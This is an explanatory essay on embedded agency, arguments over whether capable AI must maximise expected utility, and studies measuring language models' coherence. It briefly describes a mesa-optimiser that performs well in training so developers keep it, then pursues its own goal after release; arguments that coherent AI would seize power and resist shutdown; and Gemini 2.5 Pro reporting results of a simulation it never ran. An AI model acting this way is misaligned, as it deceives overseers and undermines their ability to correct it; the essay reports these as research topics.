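An embedded agent can rarely model the world completely, because a complete model would have to include the agent's memory, and so the model itself. The known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Without realizability, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any one of its hypotheses. However long it runs, its total prediction loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight π by at most log₂(1/π) bits, or about 10 bits for a weight of 1 in 1,000. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent whose hypotheses are all false may switch between them forever, and that good predictions do not guarantee good choices.

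Other agents make modelling harder still. If each pricing agent predicted the other by running its code, the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Game theorists avoid this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. But this assumes the agents know what their rivals will do, without explaining how they could learn it. They could learn it if each began by assigning some positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition called a "grain of truth". However, adding a rival's strategy to an agent's hypotheses can change the agent's own best strategy, which the rival must then add to its hypotheses, and so on.

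In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved this logical problem with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. The agents still need unlimited computing power, however.

Limited agents are also uncertain about what follows from what they already know, and orthodox theory, as Doyle noted, doesn't allow for this. The usual defence of ordinary probability theory is that an agent with coherent probabilities is safe from Dutch books, which are sets of bets at its own stated odds that make it lose whatever happens. But if a purchasing agent hasn't worked out which combination of 60 orders is cheapest, someone who has could offer it such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues responded in 2016 with logical induction,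 which requires an agent to be safe only from Dutch books that a rival could find by reasonably quick computation.

### Reasoning about successors

An embedded agent may be able to rewrite its own code or build a replacement. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a better program to take over its job. It has to trust this program without predicting every order the program will place, because if it could predict them all it would have little need for a successor. Löb's theorem causes difficulties here too, because an agent that trusts its successor on the grounds that it trusts whatever its own reasoning can prove ends up with inconsistent beliefs. If an agent instead trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. Demski and Garrabrant report solutions only for limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

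The agent also has to pass on its goals to its successor. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that correlates with what someone wants tends to stop doing so once they optimise for it. If the successor picks the supplier with the highest estimated profit, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. A wider search may lead it to unusual suppliers for which the estimate was never accurate, and suppliers who discover the formula behind the estimate can exploit it.

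One remedy is to optimise less. A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2015, starts with a range of options that are trusted on average, keeps the top fraction f by estimated value and picks one of them at random. If the average error over the whole range is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With an average error of 1, the expected overestimate is at most 10 when picking from the top 10 per cent and at most 100 when picking from the top 1 per cent. Someone still has to supply the trusted range and the error bound, and a quantiliser has no particular reason to build a successor that is also a quantiliser.

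### Keeping one's parts aligned

An agent that divides a task among its parts can work against itself. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a house-building agent that creates a part to build stairs. If this part's only goal is to build stairs, it may take space or money from the rest of the house. Its goal should take the whole house into account, but giving it the agent's entire goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

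The risk is greater when nobody designed the part. A training process searches through many possible programs and may settle on one that itself searches for whatever scores best by its own standard. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimiser. Its standard may differ from the one used in training. For example, a purchasing agent trained for profit might learn to choose by delivery time. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation could perform well during training only so that its developers would keep it, then pursue its own standard after release.

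Testing alone cannot rule this out. Suppose a program should always print 1, and the tester can't read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. In the worst case, the number of 1s the tester would have to see before being certain grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. This is a good reason to look inside programs as well as test them, though it does not show how common programs that fail this way are.

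### Putting AIXI inside the world

An obvious way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that its predictor can fail even in a simple environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct observation keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1, so its predictions never converge to the rule.

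Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing observations. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

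Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose the action sequences that cause the failure, so the proof does not show that it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case because joint AIXI, like the original AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions.

Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the set of hypotheses. Their agents consider whole "universes", programs that produce both the agent's actions and its observations, and treat each action as evidence about which universe they are in. The researchers prove that there is a predictor that covers every computable universe, as well as universes containing agents that use the predictor themselves. Like a reflective oracle, this predictor is idealised. All its users must share the same prior, and they can plan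 only a limited number of steps ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem about behaviour concerns games that repeat forever, in which every player sees all past moves and knows its own rewards. It assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and, to avoid the 0/0 problem, rule out no possible history. After enough rounds, the agents very probably get arbitrarily close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent then does what is evidentially best given its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what will actually happen are almost correct.

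Unlike a Nash equilibrium, this allows copies to cooperate in a single round. In one of their examples, adapted here to use the pricing agents' profits, each agent cares only about the current round and starts with a 5 per cent belief that its rival is a copy. If the rival is not a copy, the agent expects it to hold or undercut with equal probability. If w is the probability that the rival is a copy, the expected profit is 8w + 4.5(1 − w) from holding and 3w + 6.5(1 − w) from undercutting, so the agent should hold when w is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. At first both agents undercut, so their choices match. A copy would always match and a random rival would match half the time, so each match doubles the odds that the rival is a copy. After three rounds the odds have risen from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30 per cent, and both agents hold from the fourth round.

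The outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs. If they are confident enough that an unrelated seller would always undercut, and think it unlikely enough that they face a copy of themselves, they undercut forever, which is also an equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues favour a strong initial belief in copies, because a universe with two identical agents can be described by a shorter program than one with two different agents. They also think their agents resemble today's large AI models, which can predict both actions and observations. However, their proofs are about agents that update by Bayes's rule, and they say that training neural networks to approximate this reliably remains an open problem.

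They also prove that, in any environment, any deterministic policy is the agent's best response under some set of beliefs. For example, if a pricing agent were convinced that holding its price would be a sign of a collapsing market, it would never hold its price, and so would never find out that it was wrong.

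## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

If any policy is the best one under some set of beliefs, it may seem that theory alone cannot predict how a capable agent will behave. Some researchers think it can. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published an early version of their argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It has three steps:

1. If an agent does not choose as if it were maximising expected utility, someone can use it as a money pump, by offering it trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off for certain.
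2. A sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses, because accepting them would be incompetent.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI will therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument usually add that such an AI would probably gather power and resources and resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, considers the argument a moderately important part of the case that AI threatens humanity's survival, but thinks it fails at the first step.

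### Pumping money from circular preferences

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and will pay a trader 1 cent for any swap it likes. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. It now has the same apple and 3 cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, taking 3 dollars over a hundred rounds.

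Circular preferences can arise in ordinary choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and so prefers the smaller amount each time. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three.

An agent that knows all three fruit offers in advance can avoid a loss by reasoning backwards. It sees that if it accepts the second trade, it will also accept the third and end up with the apple it started with and 3 cents less. It would rather keep the quince from the first trade, so it stops there, having paid 1 cent for a fruit it prefers to the apple.

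However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that also works on agents who plan ahead. In a version with fruit, the agent has an apple and the trader makes up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay 1 cent and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a pear.
3. Swap the apple for a quince.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers a quince to an apple. At the second offer it is therefore really choosing between a pear and a quince, and would take the pear. At the first offer it is choosing between a pear and an apple that costs 1 cent, so it pays the cent. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers.

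The agent might resolve to refuse every offer, but it would then have to turn down the quince at the last offer even though it prefers the quince. Gustafsson considers it irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice. If the agent instead stopped preferring the quince, it would be conceding that its original preferences were at fault. The case against circular preferences is therefore fairly strong.

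### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also fail to maximise expected utility because it leaves some options unranked. This violates completeness, one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory.

Suppose the purchasing agent cares about factory safety as well as profit, but has no exact rate of exchange between them. Order A brings a sure profit of 60. Order B brings 40, but comes from a much safer factory. The agent ranks neither above the other. It prefers A to A-minus, the same order with a profit of 59, but it doesn't rank A-minus against B either.

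Thornley calls the agent's attitude a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A-minus, because even a small loss breaks a tie. Thornley compares a preferential gap to choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may not make the choice any easier.

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and theorists have other ways to describe agents that violate it. For example, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) represents one agent with a family of utility functions. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the purchasing agent's utility for an order is its profit, plus a bonus for B's safety that could be anything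 from 10 to 30. B's utility is then between 50 and 70. Some functions rank B above A and others rank it below, but all rank A above A-minus.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. If the agent holds A, the trader offers to swap it for B, and then offers to swap B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up with 59 when it could have kept 60. But it may also refuse either swap, so this pump is less reliable than the one with fruit.

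Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose any option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B, which it does not consider worse than A.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose it turns down X and must then choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. Z would then be worse than X too, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

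Some cautious rules work less well. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Such an agent would never end up with A-minus. But if the trader offered B in exchange for A, and then A-plus in exchange for B, the agent would refuse the first swap. It would be left with A, worth 60, when it could have had A-plus, worth 61.

### What the theorems prove

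Writers who make the exploitation argument often cite "coherence theorems" in support. Thornley examined these theorems and found none stating that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

| Theorem | What it proves | What the argument still needs |
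|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility | A reason to think that violating the axioms leads to losses |
| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent probabilities expose an agent to bets that it is certain to lose | Some constraint on preferences as well as probabilities |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | A connection to preferences and losses |
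| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility under some probabilities | A defence of completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

Omohundro did try to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses, but Thornley points out that the derivation overlooks completeness.

Thornley's title annoyed some readers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the theorems are real and obviously relevant to whether agents are coherent. This dispute is mostly about the term "coherence theorem", which Thornley had defined as a theorem that connects failing to maximise expected utility with dominated strategies. Habryka made a fairer challenge when he asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. One possible answer is a program that keeps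 to a default whenever it faces an unfamiliar choice. If the purchasing agent had no experience of trading profit for safety, it might keep its existing order whether that order was worth 60 or 59, and a firm might well want it to do so.

### A stronger pump for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump with A-minus is unreliable, and has designed one that is meant to force the agent to lose. It relies on a principle of precaution, that an agent should not put itself in a position where it might end up with something worse and could not end up with anything better. Suppose the purchasing agent holds A, worth 60, and a trader makes up to four offers. As before, accepting one ends the trading:

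1. Pay 1 and keep A, leaving a profit of 59.
2. Pay 2 and keep A, leaving a profit of 58.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B-minus, which is B with a profit of 39 instead of 40.

At the fourth offer the agent could choose either way, because it does not rank A against B-minus. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with B-minus, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything it prefers to B. As a precaution, it should accept B. At the second offer it would then choose between B and 58, which it does not rank, so it might accept 58. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with 58 instead of 59, and could not get it anything it prefers to 59. So the agent accepts the first offer, paying 1 to keep an order that it could have kept for free.

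An agent that follows Thornley's rule escapes this pump too. If it had refused B, it would also refuse B-minus, and if it had refused 59, it would also refuse 58. It takes no risk by waiting, so it can turn down all four offers.

Gustafsson anticipated this kind of reply. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still open. Once the agent can no longer have B, the fact that it once could gives it no reason to reject B-minus. An agent that chose B-minus at that point would not be making a mistake, so the agent at the third offer cannot assume that it will refuse.

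Thornley answers that Gustafsson is defending a claim about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction. Even if choosing B-minus would be rational, an advanced agent might have a policy of not choosing it, which would save it money. This seems right about the prediction. A developer doesn't have to settle the philosophical debate about sunk costs before giving a purchasing agent a list of the offers it has refused. The policy wouldn't help an agent with circular preferences, though, because that agent can avoid the loss only by giving up something it prefers.

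The dispute over completeness also affects other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, and for the version of independence that the expected-utility theorem needs, assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If advanced agents can have gaps in their preferences without losing anything, these arguments do not show that such agents will satisfy those two axioms.

Thornley's rule has a side effect that narrows the disagreement. After the agent has turned down A, it treats B as if it were better than A-minus. Each refusal closes some gaps in the agent's preferences, and after enough refusals it would behave as if its preferences were complete. This could take a very long time or never happen, but someone who watched only the agent's choices might not notice the remaining gaps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) is concerned only with whether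 a utility function would describe an AI's behaviour, and he suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Thornley wants to know whether the AI would really decide by maximising expected utility.

Some arguments for completeness do not use money pumps. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears imagine two lives, a and b, that we cannot rank, even if we make a slightly better. Suppose one coin toss decides which of two people gets a and which gets b. A second toss gives both people the improved version of a on heads and b on tails. The second toss is better for each person, who has the same chance of b but would otherwise get the improved a instead of a. Yet we cannot rank any outcome of the second toss against any outcome of the first, which suggests that neither toss is better. Anyone who believes in incomparable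 lives has to reject either the conclusion that the second toss is better or the conclusion that neither is. This is a real difficulty for incomparable values, but an AI could still have gaps in its preferences even if all values were comparable.

More recently, in *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out exactly when tests like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and are arguably a problem only if the underlying preferences are complete.

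### Whether an advanced AI would avoid every sure loss

Bales starts with a different axiom, continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any chance of a disaster, however small, in return for an ordinary gain. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of the disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. The agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, even if the trade looks wasteful. Gustafsson calls the case against such agents only "almost a money-pump argument". Bales adds that a capable AI might have such preferences, for example if it considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

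The second step of the argument, that advanced AI will avoid sure losses, has some support. Developers work hard to make their systems capable, keep only the best ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. Bales accepts that this probably makes systems less exploitable, but doubts that it would remove every weakness.

One of his reasons comes from company boards. Suppose two of three board members prefer plan X to plan Y, a different two prefer Y to Z, and a third pair prefers Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular. Many boards still vote this way, even though their companies face fierce competition. Presumably circular preferences rarely lose them money, or majority voting has advantages that make up for the losses.

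Bales also argues that avoiding money pumps is less useful than it sounds. An agent loses nothing to a pump unless someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Cheats also have easier methods. A supplier could forge delivery records to take money from a purchasing agent whose preferences satisfied every axiom.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers who spend time removing circular preferences have less time to teach the agent to spot forged records. Exact consistency also requires an impossible amount of computation if the agent distinguishes between enough situations. An agent with circular preferences may also prefer not to have a consistent successor. If the fruit trader built a replacement that preferred apples to quinces, the replacement would pay to swap quinces for apples, and by the original's preferences it would be paying to become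 worse off.

Bales thinks that these costs probably outweigh the benefits of complete immunity. He has no figures for either, and he notes that developers with enough resources might not have to choose between consistency and other skills. It is easier to accept his weaker conclusion that development will probably push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often and where others are likely to exploit them.

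### Does the conclusion predict anything?

Even if an advanced AI did act as if it were maximising expected utility, knowing this might not help us predict what it would do. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor twitching is maximising a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, the fruit buyer who paid 3 cents to get the same apple back might have wanted a quince at noon, a pear at one o'clock and an apple at two.

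Bales agrees and concludes that the argument needs some independent limit on what an AI might want. Scientists who explain behaviour as rational deal with the same problem by fixing the goals before they test the model. For future AI, Bales suggests studying what current training methods produce, or arguing that AI systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. But if researchers knew what an AI wanted, that knowledge might help them predict its behaviour more than the expected-utility model would.

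*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) defends a weaker form of the argument. Grace accepts that a utility function exists for any behaviour. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been cheated by the airline. But she argues that pressure towards coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out, because it acts on the preferences an agent actually has rather than ones an observer could invent.

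For example, Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week, 1 dollar more than at first, and cannot attend the morning classes. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, both it and its developers have a reason to change how it decides, even though an observer could explain its choices by saying that it likes accepting offers.

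Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on a figure in between rather than come to prefer one particular sequence of red and blue balls. Once it has settled, it will also waste less and so get more of what it wants.

This is a good answer to people who use Shah's objection to dismiss the argument altogether, but it leaves open how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace says that nobody knows. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the choices that Allais described. According to AI Impacts, an agent would change itself to avoid losses only if it detected the inconsistency, faced a realistic chance of losing enough to care, responded by wanting to become coherent, and could alter its own preferences. Developers can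 do some of this for the agent, but they also have to notice the problem.

Grace's examples involve agents that value the same thing inconsistently. Her argument applies less well to gaps, because Thornley's rule lets an agent avoid the losses and keep the gaps. Pressure to avoid waste therefore does not always push an agent to maximise expected utility.

### What would settle the question

A proof with realistic assumptions could settle part of the question. The money pumps above assume that the agent knows every offer in advance, which a purchasing agent rarely does. Without this knowledge, even an agent that maximises expected utility can lose out, for example by selling a part for 50 in the morning before an offer of 60 arrives in the afternoon. A useful theorem would therefore have to show that, when both have the same limited information, agents with gaps in their preferences do worse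 than agents without them, even if those with gaps remember what they have refused and follow a rule like Thornley's.

The other possibility is evidence about what training does. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, counts preferences as complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent. A single forced choice cannot test this, because a model with a gap in its preferences will also pick an option. A tester has to improve one option slightly and offer the choice again. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses A and B about equally often. If raising A's profit from 60 to 61 makes it choose A every time, it was indifferent. If it still sometimes chooses B until A's profit passes 70, it has a gap. Repeating the test during training would show whether the gap shrinks.

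The result would need careful interpretation, because developers may remove gaps without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers collecting human preferences for training generally make people choose between two answers, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Forcing a choice can also make a perfectly rational person look inconsistent. If a model trained on such data had complete preferences, the cause might be how the data was collected rather than pressure to avoid losses.

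A better experiment would train one copy of a model on forced choices and another on data that allowed people to answer "I can't compare these". Both copies would then learn to trade in a market where others tried to exploit them. If the second copy lost the gaps in its preferences as it became a better trader, that would support Grace. If it kept them and traded as well as the first copy, it would be an example of the capable agent with incomplete preferences that Habryka asked for. Developers might want to build such agents, since Thornley proposed in 2024 that incomplete preferences could help make an AI that lets people shut it down.

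## How coherently do today's language models choose?

Researchers can measure how coherent current language models are by asking a model many related questions and checking whether a single set of probabilities or a single utility function fits all its answers. This doesn't require knowing the right answers.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

Suppose someone asks the purchasing agent how likely supplier B is to deliver on time, and it answers 0.8. In a separate conversation, someone else asks how likely B is to be late, and it answers 0.3. If the agent treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if B is on time and 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if B is late. The two tickets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because they cost 1.10 together and pay back exactly 1 whether or not B is late.

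The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities someone states for a finite collection of events fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A tester who shows that no Dutch book exists has therefore checked everything the laws of probability require of those answers.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to grade models. They first list the most detailed outcomes that the events distinguish. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if outcome j belongs to event i and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. The largest profit that the bettor can guarantee is

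max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on total stakes is necessary because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Maximizing the profit within this limit is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, z is a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the usual size of its daily movements. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. A bettor can buy one unit of each part and sell one unit of the whole:

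| | z from −1 to 0 | z from 0 to 1 | Any other z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the first part | 0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Bet on the second part | −0.3833 | 0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Bet against the whole | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | 0.8167 |
| Total profit | 0.0334 | 0.0334 | 0.0334 |

The bettor has staked three units, so the sure profit is about 0.011 per unit.

This figure also measures how far the model is from coherence. Raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 gives about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, which are coherent, and no smaller change would be enough. In general, if some coherent probabilities lie within a distance d of the stated ones, the bettor's average profit under those probabilities is at most d per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average. By the minimax theorem from game theory, a bettor can always guarantee a profit per unit staked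 equal to the smallest such d.

### Coherent forecasts and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. In the main test they withheld the company's name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the certain and impossible ones. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, as different users would. The whole study covers 15 models, 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and 365,100 answers.

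The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The average sure profit against it was about 0.002 per unit staked, and the profit reached 0.01 for only 6 of the 100 pairs. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. Making a typical set of its answers coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 0.2.

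The study also included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These models are much newer and more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, but they were less coherent in this test. A firm therefore can't assume that a newer model's probabilities will be more coherent. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy but would not justify incoherent forecasts.

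Irrelevant details had a large effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent, some by about a factor of ten. The most harmful were an expression of optimism and a remark that the requester knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 per cent. The gut feeling could reduce coherence by pulling every answer towards 0.7, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite would then no longer add up to 1.

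Information or instructions that seemed useful could also make the model less coherent. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count them itself and start from the result made it much less coherent. Adding a relevant news headline also reduced its coherence. Chance variation explains little of this, since the model gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question.

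The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions were in one message. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found much the same in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which tested three models on 30 sets of related questions about politics, technology and other current events. In separate conversations, the models were usually open to a Dutch book on more than half of the sets. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to one on 10 per cent of the sets and Gemma-4-31B on only one of the 30. These models can evidently apply the laws of probability when the related questions appear together.

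### Changing one's mind

A coherent agent must also have a consistent plan for changing its probabilities. Suppose the purchasing agent gives B a probability of 0.8 while it waits for an audit that it thinks is equally likely to go well or badly. If it would move to 0.9 after a good audit and 0.5 after a bad one, it expects to end up at 0.7 on average, so it has no good reason to say 0.8 now. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bettor could exploit such a gap by trading before and after the news. For a gap of D in the probability of a single event, the bettor can take up to D/(1 + D) of the agent's money for certain, which here is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent.

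Filbry and colleagues tested how well language models update their beliefs by having them play Twenty Questions and identify imaginary proteins from the results of experiments. In the protein task, they gave the models every probability needed to calculate the right answer with Bayes's rule. By the end, every model that answered without reasoning gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent that also chose its own experiments.

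Reasoning made a large difference. On the simpler version of the protein task, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent. On a harder version, no simple formula gave the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent. A firm whose purchasing agent has to combine several pieces of evidence about a supplier should therefore give the agent a way to do the calculation and check that the calculation was done.

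### Do models obey the four axioms?

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) turned the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into questions for language models. They tested small open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

To test completeness, researchers asked a model to choose between two options, such as 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, then swapped the order and asked again. The model failed if its choice changed or it declined to compare the options. For transitivity, they looked for circular choices among three options. For continuity, they offered either 20 dollars for certain or a gamble that paid 30 or 10 dollars, and raised the chance of winning 30 in steps of 5 percentage points. The model should switch from the sure sum to the gamble only once. For independence,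 they checked whether adding the same third possibility to two gambles reversed the model's choice between them.

Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that did not. Part of this improvement may be better arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their winnings, so a model could pass by calculating expected winnings correctly. That ability is useful in a purchasing agent, but it does not show that the model has its own consistent attitude to risk. The completeness test also counts "incomparable" as a failure, though Thornley would deny that a gap in an agent's preferences is irrational.

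When given no goal, the reasoning models tended to choose the option with the higher expected winnings. A purchasing agent built on such a model would probably choose supplier B, with an expected profit of 70, unless the firm told it to be cautious. For a firm that could not survive a loss of 50, this default is more worrying than an occasional violation of an axiom.

Some odd behaviour remained even with reasoning. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to price objects, it would sell an object for less than it would pay for it, whereas people usually ask for more. If a purchasing agent behaved this way, a trader could sell it a part for 12, buy it back for 10, and make 2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models helpful may also have taught them to avoid asking high prices. Qwen3-4B also needed less compensation for a long delay than for a short one,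 though the larger Qwen3-8B did not.

Most of the models also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. Naudé had suggested that developers could avoid this human dislike by selecting agents without it, but these models seem to have it more strongly than people do. But the test does not quite show a violation of expected utility. The model chose between an urn with equal numbers of winning red balls and losing black ones, and an urn with an unknown mixture. Always choosing the first urn is consistent with believing that the second contains fewer red balls. To rule this out, the researchers would have to make black the winning colour and see whether the model still preferred the first urn. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem to have no aversion to unknown odds.

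Prompts about emotion could override the models' calculations. When Tak and colleagues told models to act mildly afraid, the models never chose to gamble, however good the odds. A user could therefore make a purchasing agent extremely cautious by changing only the tone of a request.

### Utility functions for language models

*Utility Engineering* looks at preferences over a much wider range of outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

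They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The better the fitted function predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent they consider the model.

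Larger models did better on this measure. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if choices were made by tossing a coin. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of these values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

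Critics doubt that a good fit shows this much. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that philosophers have long considered it easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise it prefers A to B, B to the improved A, and the improved A to A, which is a cycle.

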